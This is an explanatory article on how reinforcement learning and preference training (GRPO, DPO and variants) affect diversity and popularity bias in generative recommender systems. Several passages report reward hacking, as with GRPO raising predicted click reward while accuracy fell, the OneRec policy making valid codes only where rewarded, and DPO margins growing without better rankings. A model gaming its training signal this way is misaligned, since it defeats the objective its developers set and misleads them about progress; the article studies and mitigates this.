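Beam search avoids duplicates altogether. With a width of 16, the software keeps the 16 most probable partial codes or titles at each position, tries every valid next token for each, and keeps the 16 most probable extensions. The finished candidates are all different, so each item contributes only once to the update and the policy can compare more alternatives. Accuracy improved on both datasets, measured here by HR@10:

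| Sampling method | Industrial | Toys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.1447 | 0.0820 |
| 24 candidates, keep 16 | 0.1540 | 0.0901 |
| Beam search | 0.1705 | 0.1086 |

Beam search still explores only items to which the policy already assigns a high probability. An item ranked 17th will usually be left out of the group every time, whereas random sampling would occasionally include it. A larger group helps up to a point. In OneRec, increasing the number of candidates from 128 to 512 raised the predicted chance of a view from 0.2303 to 0.2350, but 2,048 candidates raised it only to 0.2352. The engineers suspect that the reference model wasn't varied enough to supply better candidates.

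Beam search also guarantees a perfect score on the diversity measure used by Tan and colleagues, even if every shopper's group contains the same 16 items.

### Purchases that the policy never finds

Under the exact-match rule, a group without the purchased item gets only zeros, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that example. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Unreachable Rewards* that about 55% of groups on an Amazon arts dataset and 63% on musical instruments still got only zeros at the end of training. If the first code is wrong, the policy can't reach the purchased item, because later codes only narrow the selection within the wrong branch.

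To reduce the share of groups without a learning signal, the researchers give the policy a hint during training. Before reward training, they find the shortest initial part of the purchased item's code that lets the fine-tuned model find the item among 16 candidates. The policy receives that part and generates the rest. GRPO trains the policy only on the part it generated, while supervised training teaches it the hinted part. The policy gets no hints when it makes real recommendations. With hints, the share of groups without a learning signal fell to about 12% and 17%.

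| Dataset | HR@5: fine-tuned | HR@5: GRPO | HR@5: with hints | HR@50: fine-tuned | HR@50: GRPO | HR@50: with hints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruments | 0.0932 | 0.1027 | 0.1009 | 0.1844 | 0.1681 | 0.1985 |
| Arts | 0.0949 | 0.1031 | 0.1048 | 0.1941 | 0.1906 | 0.2006 |
| Games | 0.0503 | 0.0544 | 0.0558 | 0.1998 | 0.1815 | 0.2012 |

Ordinary GRPO made the top five recommendations more accurate on all three datasets but the top 50 less accurate. This is consistent with training promoting items the policy already ranked highly at the expense of other plausible items. With hints, the top five and the top 50 were both more accurate than before reward training. A more accurate top 50 gives more users a chance of finding what they want, but it doesn't show whether different users receive different items.

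### Pushing down bad items

Penalising a bad item can also narrow recommendations, because the probability it loses shifts to other items. Under the gradient formula given by Zheng and colleagues, penalising an item with probability p lowers its logit in proportion to 1 − p. The same update raises every other item's logit in proportion to that other item's probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase.

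Here is the effect of one large step against the soap in a simple model with four products:

| Item | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shampoo | 60% | 71% |
| Oil | 25% | 21% |
| Comb | 10% | 7% |
| Soap | 5% | 1% |

The oil and the comb lose probability, although neither received a penalty. Rewarding the soap would instead lower the shampoo's logit more than the oil's or the comb's.

The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a "squeezing effect", a term from earlier work on language models. OneRec represents each video by three codes, each with 8,192 possible values. This allows about 550 billion combinations, many more than there are videos. Before reward training, the model had learned to produce mostly valid combinations, meaning ones that matched a real video. Penalties for low-scoring videos then moved so much probability to the combinations that were already most likely that some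 valid ones became about as improbable as invalid ones. The share of generated combinations that were valid fell below 50%.

This happened even though Kuaishou's engineers ran supervised training alongside reinforcement learning, in place of a KL penalty, and used a version of GRPO that limits large updates against bad items. Other systems block invalid codes during generation. Doing so here would have hidden the problem without restoring the share that valid codes had lost.

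Standard GRPO lacks that limit. In a model with one token per item, if a bad item's probability has risen from 0.5% to 1% since the frozen copy generated the candidates, GRPO pushes its logit down with a strength of 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 times the size of the advantage. The push grows with the ratio of the current probability to the old one, so a few bad items can dominate the update. Zheng and colleagues found that on Amazon's Sports data, accuracy collapsed just as updates against bad items began to outweigh updates in favour of good ones.

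Their alternative, GBPO, makes the strength of a push depend on the item's current probability, so the same bad item at 1% would get a push of only 0.01 times the advantage. They tested it on a dataset of reviews from Steam, a computer game platform, with three runs per method. Accuracy collapsed at some point in every run of the five rival methods but in no GBPO run. The best accuracy before any collapse was similar (an HR@10 of 0.0901 for GBPO and 0.0872 to 0.0908 for the others), so the main benefit on this dataset was stability.

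Zheng and colleagues also tracked entropy, which is high when a policy spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on a few. With GBPO, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. But entropy describes the policy's choices for a given history, so it can be high even if every user gets the same mixture. Zheng and colleagues did not evaluate diversity or fairness.

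### A reward for valid codes

To fix OneRec, Kuaishou's engineers added a reward for valid codes. They selected five candidates from each group of 128, gave an advantage of 1 to those that matched a real video, and ignored those that didn't. Penalising the invalid codes would have caused more squeezing.

At first, OneRec's training rewarded valid codes only among the five most probable of the 128 candidates in each group. All five soon became valid in every group, but the share of valid codes among all 128 rose for a while and then fell. The policy had learned to produce valid codes only where they earned a reward. This mattered because OneRec generates hundreds of candidates when it serves users.

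Selecting five candidates at random worked much better, and overall validity rose steadily to 95% without declining. Any candidate might now count towards the reward, so the policy could no longer earn it by improving only its top-ranked candidates. Validity doesn't measure variety, though, because a model that generated the same few real videos for everyone would score 100%.

### Items the reward model hardly knows

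Reward models learn from what people did with the items a platform showed them, so they have little evidence about the rest. Suppose an item's true click rate is 4%. After 10,000 displays, an estimate from its own clicks will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. After 25 displays, it will typically be off by about 4 points, which is as large as the click rate itself. Using data from similar items can reduce this error but doesn't remove it.

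If the reward model underrates an obscure item that a shopper would like, training favours a popular one instead. If it overrates an obscure item, training is likely to teach the recommender to exploit the mistake, because GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring recommendations whether or not their scores are accurate.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, examined a reward model at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. For the reward, they used click predictions from a ranking model the company already had in use. For each example, they generated 50 or 128 candidates and compared where the policy and the reward model ranked the item the shopper actually chose. They counted an example as hard if the policy ranked that item outside its top third.

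| Examples | Candidates | Average position, policy | Average position, reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 50 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| All | 128 | 35.6 | 35.9 |
| Hard | 50 | 30.1 | 18.7 |
| Hard | 128 | 77.1 | 46.3 |

Over all examples, the reward model was no better than the policy it was meant to train. It looks much better on hard examples, but part of that advantage arises because hard examples are defined as those where the policy does badly. Even a random order of 50 candidates would put the chosen item at about position 25 on average. The reward model's average position of 18.7 is still clearly better than chance, so the model contains useful information.

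Xu and colleagues attribute the reward model's errors to items that shoppers rarely saw. The model did relatively worse with 128 candidates, which fits this explanation because a longer list probably includes more of these items. But they didn't compare its errors on rarely and frequently shown items, which would be a more direct test.

### Using the reward only where it seems reliable

The AdaGRPO method trains on every purchase or click with ordinary supervised learning and adds GRPO only for examples that pass two tests. First, the example must be hard for the policy. Second, the reward model must place the chosen item in its top third and five candidates generated for other shoppers in roughly the bottom tenth. About 12% to 13% of examples passed both tests in the analysis above.

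At the end of training, the results were as follows. The last column gives the rate of hallucinated products:

| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and supervised learning on all examples | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

With GRPO alone, the average predicted click reward for the top ten rose from 0.198 to 0.216 while accuracy fell, a clear example of reward hacking. AdaGRPO avoided the fall in accuracy, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. When Xu and colleagues divided the test examples into five equal groups by difficulty, AdaGRPO's average gain over the mixture of GRPO and supervised learning was only about 0.05 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the overall gain of 0.57 points.

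The method also has not solved reward hacking at larger scale. Xu and colleagues limited training to 175,000 histories from one week, partly because accuracy dropped sharply when they trained with standard GRPO on more data.

In a live test of about a week, AdaGRPO raised the click rate by 0.27% and the number of product categories shown by 0.25%, compared with the system then in use. This is some evidence that recommendations didn't collapse into fewer categories. It doesn't rule out a smaller range of products within each category, because the results don't include the number of different items shown across users.

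### Training without a reward model

Another team at JD.com removed the reward model. In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that a ranking model scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so the policy can raise its score without making better recommendations. They don't measure this error directly, but they compare their system with one trained on a ranking model's scores.

During initial training, the model receives an instruction that names the desired outcome, such as a click or an order. Later, it generates several candidate lists, and training reinforces the one that best matches what the shopper clicked or bought. Partial matches also count, weighted by the position of each matching code, so the reward is less sparse than under the exact-match rule.

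A second copy of the model acts as a teacher. It is also given the items the shopper went on to click or buy, which the deployed policy won't have. When the teacher is confident about the next code, training uses its score for the code the policy chose. When it is uncertain, training makes the policy match the teacher's whole distribution, so that the policy doesn't settle on one option too early.

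For those uncertain cases, Tang and colleagues use KL(teacher ‖ policy), the reverse of the usual penalty, KL(policy ‖ teacher). The order matters for diversity. Suppose the teacher gives two options 50% each, and the policy moves from a split of 99% and 1% to one of 99.9% and 0.1%. The usual penalty rises only from 0.64 to 0.69. The reversed one rises from 1.61 to 2.76, and it grows without limit as the policy's probability for the second option approaches zero.

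In offline tests, the complete method reached an HR@1 of 5.64% and an HR@512 of 44.14%. Removing the term for uncertain cases lowered these to 5.59% and 43.80%, and supervised training alone gave 5.52% and 43.65%. The term's gains were small but larger further down the list, as one would expect if it preserved plausible alternatives. The system trained on a ranking model's scores had an HR@1 of 5.54% but an HR@512 of 43.09%, slightly below the starting model's 43.24%.

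Only one of the six live tests covered this later stage of training. In that test, the value of goods sold rose by 4.25%, which was barely statistically significant, and the conversion rate rose by 0.56%, which was not significant. These results concern accuracy and sales, so they don't show whether the method increased the number of different products that JD.com's customers saw.

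## How training on preference pairs shifts recommendations towards popular items

Training on preference pairs doesn't require a reward model, but the rejected items are usually drawn at random from the catalogue. In the pair "oil over beard trimmer", for example, the shopper never saw the trimmer, so they didn't reject it.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average over all pairs of

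loss = −ln σ(m), with m = β · [ln(π(w) ÷ π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l) ÷ π_ref(l))].

The chosen item is w, the rejected one is l, π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ(m) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m)) turns the margin m into a probability that the shopper prefers w to l. At the start the margin is 0, so this preference probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the policy's probability for the oil from 1% to 2% and lowers the trimmer's from 1% to 0.5%, the margin becomes β · ln 4. With β = 1, the preference probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. With β = 0.1, the preference probability rises only to 53% and the loss falls only to 0.63, so the policy has to move much further from its starting point to fit the same pairs.

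### Why random rejected items favour popular ones

In SPRec, Gao and colleagues derived the policy that minimises this loss, given unlimited data and training time. For shoppers with a particular history, let p(i) be item i's share of the chosen items and q(i) its share of the rejected ones.

DPO assumes that each item has a hidden reward r(i), and that the odds of a shopper preferring a to b are R(a) ÷ R(b), where R(i) = e^r(i). Pairs with a chosen and b rejected occur with frequency p(a) · q(b), and pairs the other way round with frequency p(b) · q(a). The rewards fit the data best when the predicted odds equal the actual ones:

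R(a) ÷ R(b) = [p(a) · q(b)] ÷ [p(b) · q(a)].

Setting R(i) = p(i) ÷ q(i) achieves this for every pair of items at once, so the implicit reward is ln(p(i) ÷ q(i)) plus a constant. Putting it into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from the previous section, gives

π*(i) = π_ref(i) · (p(i) ÷ q(i))^(1/β) ÷ Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a shop sells only three products. The shampoo accounts for 60% of purchases, the oil for 30% and the soap for 10%, and the fine-tuned model already recommends them in these proportions. Random rejected items give each product a third of the rejections. With β = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the new shares are proportional to 0.6 × 0.6², 0.3 × 0.3² and 0.1 × 0.1². The table shows the result for this and two other values of β:

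| | Shampoo | Oil | Soap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| β = 0.5 | 88.5% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.95% | 0.05% | almost 0 |

The shampoo gains only because it appears among the chosen items more often than among the rejected ones. With β = 0.5, the shift also raises the expected share of correct recommendations from 46% to 56%, so it would look like an improvement in an accuracy test.

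If each product had the same share of the rejected items as of the chosen ones, p ÷ q would be 1 for every product and the best policy would be the one the shop started with. According to Gao and colleagues' own formula, then, the mismatch between chosen and rejected items causes the shift, and a small β magnifies it. They blame the narrowing on DPO's KL penalty, which tends to concentrate a policy on the peaks of a distribution, but that penalty is the same whichever items the software rejects.

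### Where the prediction holds and where it doesn't

Gao and colleagues first tested the prediction on new users. They took 100 films from MovieLens and 100 books from Goodreads, divided each set into five groups by popularity, and trained a language model to recommend them without user history. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) slightly favoured the most popular group. After DPO with random rejected items, almost all recommendations came from that group.

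Their main experiment gave the model users' histories and produced a very different result. It included two existing variants of DPO that use several random rejected items for each chosen one. S-DPO compares the chosen item with all of them at once through a softmax, while DMPO compares it with their average. The table gives the DivRatio, where a higher value means more variety across users:

| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | CDs and vinyl | Steam |
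| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.320 | 0.194 |
| DMPO | 0.183 | 0.156 | 0.312 | 0.227 |
| S-DPO | 0.182 | 0.158 | 0.322 | 0.208 |
| SPRec's schedule, supervised steps only | 0.196 | 0.135 | 0.314 | 0.222 |
| SPRec's schedule, random rejected items | 0.219 | 0.138 | 0.363 | 0.286 |
| SPRec | 0.281 | 0.209 | 0.386 | 0.293 |

DMPO and S-DPO barely differed from SFT, and they raised diversity more often than they lowered it. With S-DPO, the share of recommendations going to the three most recommended items also fell on three of the four datasets. The two rows for SPRec's schedule (explained below) make a cleaner comparison because the training differs only in whether it includes DPO steps. Adding DPO with random rejected items raised the DivRatio on all four datasets, while the share of the top three items rose on two and fell on the other two. These results don't support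 Gao and colleagues' conclusion that DPO inherently biases a recommender towards a few items.

Using several rejected items doesn't explain the discrepancy, at least for S-DPO. If one item in a group was chosen and the rest were drawn at random, each item's probability of being the chosen one is still proportional to p ÷ q, so S-DPO's best policy is the same as ordinary DPO's.

A better explanation is that p depends on the user's history. Suppose half of the shoppers have the preferences in the earlier example, and the other half buy the soap 60% of the time and the shampoo 10%. With β = 0.5, DPO would concentrate each shopper's recommendations on her own favourite. Overall, no single product would dominate, because the shampoo and the soap would each rise from 35% to 44%, while the oil, everyone's second choice, would fall from 30% to 11%. But when the model has no information about users,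 p is overall popularity, and everyone's recommendations move towards the same items.

DPO also leaves the order of the items unchanged if the reference policy already matches the data, as it does in these examples, so a system that always displays the most probable item would display the same items as before. Finally, the formula describes the policy after training has converged, and real training stops earlier.

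In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared five popularity groups and found that, after DPO, the model recommended items from the most popular groups more often and items from the least popular groups less often. They trained for three epochs (full passes through the data) with one random rejected item per pair, so their model may have come closer to the theoretical optimum. This result doesn't directly contradict the DivRatio figures, because a model can favour popular groups more strongly while still recommending as many different items.

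### Using the model's own recommendations as rejected items

SPRec instead uses the model's own recommendations as the rejected items. In each round, the current model recommends an item for every history in the training data. A supervised step then trains the model on the items people chose, and a DPO step raises the probability of those items relative to the model's recommendations. This is called self-play because the model is trained against its own earlier output. Gao and colleagues ran five rounds, each with half of their 4,096 training examples.

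If the model recommends the shampoo to 80% of shoppers but only 60% buy it, the shampoo is the chosen item in 60 of every 100 pairs and the rejected item in 80. The ratio of its purchase share to its recommendation share (p ÷ q) is 0.75, so training lowers its probability. An oil with 30% of purchases and 15% of recommendations has a ratio of 2, so training raises its probability. These adjustments don't require popularity labels or exposure targets.

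The formula also suggests a risk. With the current model as both the reference policy and the source of rejected items, one complete round of DPO gives

new π(i) ∝ π(i) · (p(i) ÷ π(i))^(1/β).

With β = 1, this equals p, so a single round would make recommendations match purchases. With β = 0.5, the round overcorrects. If the shares start at 88.5% for the shampoo, 11.1% for the oil and 0.4% for the soap, the next round would change them to 11%, 22% and 67%, though the soap accounts for only 10% of purchases. The round after that would restore the starting shares. In practice each round is short, and the supervised step pulls the model back towards real purchases, so the swings should be much smaller.

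SPRec had the highest DivRatio on all four datasets, and the three most recommended items took a smaller share than after SFT alone. On MovieLens, that share fell from 26% to 15%. Its category proportions were also closer to users' histories than those of the fine-tuned model, as measured by MGU. The results for accuracy, measured by NDCG@5, are more mixed:

| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | CDs and vinyl | Steam |
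| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.0281 | 0.0236 | 0.0130 | 0.0766 |
| S-DPO | 0.0258 | 0.0314 | 0.0106 | 0.0810 |
| SPRec's schedule, random rejected items | 0.0230 | 0.0310 | 0.0150 | 0.0837 |
| SPRec without supervised steps | 0.0149 | 0.0206 | 0.0126 | 0.0868 |
| SPRec | 0.0319 | 0.0250 | 0.0140 | 0.0893 |

On Goodreads, SPRec's top five recommendations included the hidden book for 33 of 1,000 test users, compared with 42 for S-DPO, making SPRec about 20% less accurate. This difference could easily be due to chance, and so could SPRec's lead on MovieLens. The gains in diversity are much larger and appear on every dataset, so they are better established than any effect on accuracy.

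Without its supervised steps, SPRec lost more than half of its accuracy on MovieLens, and the top three items' share of recommendations fell to 8%. Self-play may have pushed popular films down too far, but Gao and colleagues didn't check which films replaced them.

On MovieLens, diversity and accuracy both declined steadily as random items replaced a growing proportion of the rejected items taken from the model's own recommendations. Using more of the model's recommendations as rejected items for each chosen film improved diversity and left accuracy about the same.

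Tan and colleagues compared SPRec with S-DPO on three other datasets. SPRec had a higher HR@10 on Amazon's toys (0.0920 against 0.0897), industrial products (0.1525 against 0.1524) and Yelp (0.0489 against 0.0467). This suggests that self-play needn't reduce accuracy, but Tan and colleagues didn't measure how many different items either method recommended.

All of these models were built for recommendation, so the results may not carry over to chat assistants that people ask to recommend a film or a shampoo. Preference pairs for an assistant often consist of two answers it wrote, with a person choosing the better one. Brands that the assistant mentions often will then appear often in both chosen and rejected answers, which is closer to self-play than to random rejection. Popular brands could still gain if the people comparing answers tend to prefer familiar names.

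### Larger margins without better recommendations

DPO's implicit reward margin can rise without any improvement in the recommendations. Suppose the model initially gives the preferred oil and the rejected trimmer a probability of 1% each, and gives 2% to a brush that the shopper doesn't want. Training leaves the oil and the brush unchanged but lowers the trimmer to 0.01% and then to 0.0001%. With β = 1, the margin rises from 0 to 4.6 and then to 9.2, but the oil still ranks below the brush.

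Tan and colleagues saw this kind of reward hacking in one variant of DPO, S-DPO. Its average margin over the rejected items diverged from NDCG@10 during training on both the industrial and the toy data. On the industrial data, HR@10 was still higher after S-DPO (0.1524) than for the fine-tuned model BIGRec (0.1370), though part of this gain may come from a change in how the software scores titles of different lengths.

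One cause of the mismatch is that training mostly improves easy comparisons. *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with DMPO, which uses the margin between the chosen item and the average over the rejected items. Suppose there are 15 rejected items, and the model already considers 14 of them much less likely than the chosen one. Lowering the log probabilities of all 14 by 1 raises the margin by 14β/15. Lowering the remaining item's by 1 raises it by only β/15, even though that item is the only one that could displace the chosen item.

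On LastFM, a music dataset, a model trained with DMPO had to pick the correct item from 21 candidates. It succeeded 62.2% of the time after training with one rejected item per example, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with 15. The training loss kept falling even though the model was getting slightly worse at ranking chosen items above rejected ones. During training, the share of rejected items that it rated at least as likely as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%.

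Their method, DynamicPO, selects the rejected items that the model rates above the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three clusters by probability and uses the most probable cluster. It also lowers β for the hardest comparisons, which allows the policy to change more. The table shows how often the model picked the correct item:

| Training | LastFM | Goodreads | Steam |
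| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DMPO | 58.5% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| DMPO with DynamicPO | 66.6% | 67.3% | 69.9% |
| S-DPO | 66.2% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| S-DPO with DynamicPO | 66.7% | 68.4% | 70.0% |

LastFM's test set has only about 122 histories, so DMPO's decline there amounts to about six wrong answers. The improvement on Goodreads is much more convincing, at roughly 80 more correct answers out of 600. Too many rejected items also hurt MPPO, another variant of DPO. It picked the correct item on LastFM 69.2% of the time with five rejected items but only 66.5% with 19, and adding DynamicPO raised its accuracy with 19 to 70.1%. S-DPO, however, did nearly as well without DynamicPO as with it. Its softmax already gives little weight to rejected items with low implicit rewards, and its accuracy on LastFM kept improving up to 19 rejected items.

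A simpler change also gives much of the benefit. Using only the three most probable rejected items raised DMPO's accuracy to 64.9% on LastFM and 66.5% on Goodreads. DynamicPO used an average of 3.4 rejected items.

Using items that the model rates highly as the rejected items should also make them more like the model's own recommendations, as in SPRec. That might counteract popularity bias, but Hu and colleagues measured only accuracy. Their test would also be poorly suited to detecting the bias. If the other 20 candidates are a random sample of the catalogue, most will be obscure, and a model can often find the correct item just by picking the most popular candidate.

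*Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which the training objective improves while recommendations stop improving or get worse, because the model concentrates too much on a small set of comparisons. Its method, SIRIUS, adds learning signals that help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones. The paper's public summary reports consistently better recommendations on several benchmarks but gives no results for diversity. DynamicPO instead improves accuracy by using fewer comparisons, which suggests a somewhat different diagnosis. Both methods are compatible with the view that the model learns very little from many current comparisons.

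### Pairs that provide too little evidence

The formula for DPO's best policy assumes that the data contain enough pairs to estimate p ÷ q for every item. Gao and colleagues trained on 4,096 examples from a MovieLens catalogue of 10,682 films. If each example had one rejected film picked at random, about two thirds of the catalogue would never be rejected. The estimated ratio would be infinite for a niche film that one person chose and no one rejected, and zero for one rejected once and never chosen. A single rejection hardly matters for a popular film with hundreds of choices.

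*Sail into the Headwind*, a study of preference training in general, separates two kinds of reward hacking that arise from such chance variation: Type I, where poor options look better than they are, and Type II, where decent options look worse than they are. The paper proves that many preference-training methods suffer from both. In a recommender, Type I could mean promoting an obscure product after one accidental purchase, and Type II could mean suppressing a good product because the software happened to draw it as a rejected item. Type II errors would tend to reduce the exposure of niche products even if the method had no systematic bias towards popular ones.

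The chosen item can also mislead. Park, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Than What Was Chosen* that real choices are often noisy and inconsistent. DPO nevertheless treats every pair as certain, and it can always reduce the loss on a single pair by widening the margin between the chosen and rejected items.

### Rejecting popular items on purpose

Liao, He and colleagues (2024), in *RosePO*, address this uncertainty and also choose the rejected items deliberately. They use three sources:

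- items that the fine-tuned model wrongly ranked above the chosen one, to improve accuracy
- items whose descriptions closely resemble the user's history, to make the model rely less on superficial similarity
- popular items, which the software draws more often the more popular they are, to reduce popularity bias.

Drawing rejected items in proportion to their popularity makes q(i) equal to item i's share of all purchases. The ratio p ÷ q then measures how much more likely this shopper is to choose the item than shoppers in general. Suppose she has a 6% chance of buying a shampoo that accounts for 5% of all purchases, and a 4% chance of buying an oil that accounts for 0.5%. The ratios are 1.2 for the shampoo and 8 for the oil, so training favours the oil. The effect resembles per-item centring of CF scores and can likewise reduce accuracy, because she is still more likely to buy the shampoo.

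RosePO also estimates how likely it is that the user would actually prefer the rejected item. It calculates this probability, ε, from SASRec's scores for the two items, s(w) and s(l), and minimises

loss = −(1 − ε) · ln σ(m) − ε · ln σ(−m), with ε = e^s(l) ÷ (e^s(w) + e^s(l)).

The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, so the best margin is s(w) − s(l). Training therefore no longer rewards ever larger margins. But it also pulls the policy's margins towards the differences between SASRec's scores, and if those scores overrate popular items, they will weaken RosePO's corrections. When SASRec scores a popular rejected item above a niche chosen one, the best margin is negative, so the pair pushes the policy towards the popular item.

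In tests with 20 random alternatives, RosePO with hard rejected items picked the correct item more often than SFT on all three datasets, with 50.5% against 46.7% on MovieLens, 54.0% against 51.7% on Goodreads and 53.2% against 51.1% on Steam. Ordinary DPO did worse than SFT on all three, with 44.8%, 50.9% and 46.7%. Rejecting popular items gave 47.6%, 53.3% and 52.6%, so it didn't reduce accuracy compared with SFT in these tests.

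Liao and colleagues also measured popularity bias, defined as the logarithm of a recommended item's popularity minus the average for the user's history. Rejecting popular items shifted recommendations towards less popular ones on all three datasets. A mixture of the three sources reduced the average bias from 0.246 to 0.174 on Steam but only from 0.186 to 0.184 on MovieLens. On Goodreads, the bias went from −0.258 to −0.330. The fine-tuned model already recommended books less popular than those in users' histories, and the mixture widened that gap.

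A lower average popularity doesn't guarantee variety, since a model could recommend the same little-known game to everyone. Gao and colleagues measured RosePO's diversity and found that its DivRatio was higher than SFT's on Goodreads (0.186 against 0.142), CDs (0.363 against 0.320) and Steam (0.231 against 0.194), but slightly lower on MovieLens (0.186 against 0.194). SPRec was more diverse than RosePO on all four datasets.

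### Looking for preferences that hold in different conditions

Zhao and colleagues treat popularity as one of several outside conditions that can make an item look more appealing than it is. During COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, people bought more medical supplies and fitness equipment. A model could learn from this that people who like one generally want the other. They show that DPO training gives increasing weight to any feature that is more common among chosen items than among rejected ones. When the rejected items are picked at random, popularity is almost always such a feature.

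Their method, CausalDPO, tries to find these conditions without labels. It clusters the training examples in each batch by the model's internal representations, giving each example a probability of belonging to each cluster. It then adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the distribution of the policy's outputs differs between clusters. This is meant to make the policy rely on preferences that hold in every cluster. The clusters corresponded roughly to popularity levels on Yelp and to time periods on MovieLens, but the method does not guarantee this.

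Zhao and colleagues tested it on data that differed from the training data. The Yelp test balanced popular and unpopular businesses, the MovieLens test used later interactions, and the Book-Crossing test filled in missing ratings to simulate readers who had seen every book. The figures are HR@10:

| Training | Yelp | MovieLens | Book-Crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.77% | 0.53% | 0.53% |
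| S-DPO | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.49% |
| SPRec | 1.02% | 0.55% | 0.39% |
| CausalDPO | 1.53% | 0.61% | 0.64% |

CausalDPO did best on all three tests but took about 20% longer to train. The Yelp result is the most relevant to popularity bias, because favouring popular businesses helps less in a balanced test. SPRec also improved on Yelp, but S-DPO was almost exactly as accurate as SFT, which is hard to reconcile with a large shift towards popular items.

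Some of these differences may have other causes. Zhao and colleagues say that their DPO experiments used a single rejected item per pair. This makes S-DPO mathematically identical to ordinary DPO, yet S-DPO reached an HR@10 of 0.49% on Book-Crossing and DPO only 0.19%. That gap is larger than CausalDPO's lead over SFT on the same test, so the smaller improvements in the table are weak evidence for CausalDPO.

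On Yelp, CausalDPO also lost less accuracy than the other methods between the most and least popular groups of businesses, with the clearest gains in the two least popular groups. People looking for a little-known restaurant would therefore get better suggestions. Zhao and colleagues didn't count how many different businesses CausalDPO recommended, so its effect on diversity is unknown.

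## How retraining, users and creators reinforce the narrowing

The training methods described so far all learn from a fixed log. On a live platform, the recommender also shapes its next log, because people can click only on what they see. The platform retrains the model on those clicks, and the items it showed most have had the most chances to be clicked. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this as a closed loop in which even small distortions compound over time. Users also develop new tastes in response to the ranking, and creators change what they make.

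### Two equally good products

Suppose the shop adds a lavender oil that shoppers like exactly as much as the rosemary oil, so that every display of either has a 5% chance of a click. In the first round the shop displays each oil 100 times. The rosemary oil gets 6 clicks and the lavender oil 4, and a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than half of the time. The shop then retrains after every 200 displays. The table shows the rosemary oil's share of displays under three rules, if later clicks match the 5% rate exactly:

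| How the shop divides the displays | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In proportion to total clicks | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to the square of total clicks | 50% | 69% | 77% | 83% | 87% |
| All to the oil with more clicks per display | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the first rule, the leader's share of clicks stays at 60%. The second round's 120 and 80 displays bring 6 and 4 more clicks, so the totals are 12 and 8. Under the second rule, the leader's share grows every round because the rule exaggerates small differences. Reward training with a weak penalty exaggerates them too.

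The third rule gives the most unequal result, even though it compares clicks per display and so corrects for how often shoppers saw each oil. The rosemary oil's recorded rate starts too high and settles towards 5% as more data comes in. The lavender oil's rate stays at 4%, which is too low, because nobody sees that oil again.

An accuracy test wouldn't reveal the mistake. From the second round on, every recorded click on an oil is on the rosemary oil, so a model that always recommends it looks perfect. According to *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), feedback on recommended items amplifies bias when it enters the training data and hides bias when it enters the test data.

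### Simulations of repeated retraining

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users who each choose one item per round while ten new items arrive. The users weigh how much they expect to like an item against how far down the list it is. They already know, on average, 98% of what an item is worth to them, so a recommender helps mainly by moving suitable items up the list. The researchers compared four common algorithms with a random order and with an ideal ranking based on users' true preferences, and ran each simulation ten times.

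The researchers measured how alike people's choices became by pairing each user with the most similar other user and calculating the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both consumed divided by the number at least one consumed. Two people with ten items each, five in common, score 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. When the algorithms trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal ranking, but the effect faded. When the algorithms retrained every round, all four made users more alike than the ideal ranking did. This difference kept growing, but users did not value what they consumed correspondingly more. The users who got the least value tended to resemble their nearest neighbour most, perhaps because the rankings pulled them towards other people's tastes.

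Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, added some of its recommendations to users' profiles and trained it again. With all three algorithms they tried, the average popularity of the recommended films rose. The share of the catalogue shown to anyone also shrank, most clearly for an algorithm called BPR, whose share had been fairly high at the start.

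They also give a formula for the drift. If a log has D interactions with items of a certain average popularity, and the platform adds K interactions with items whose popularity is higher by θ, the log's average rises by

K · θ ÷ (D + K).

With 900 old interactions, 100 new ones and a θ of 30, the rise is 3. The next model then learns from a log that leans further towards popular items. The drift continues as long as recommended items are more popular than those in the log, and it is slow when new data make up a small part of the total.

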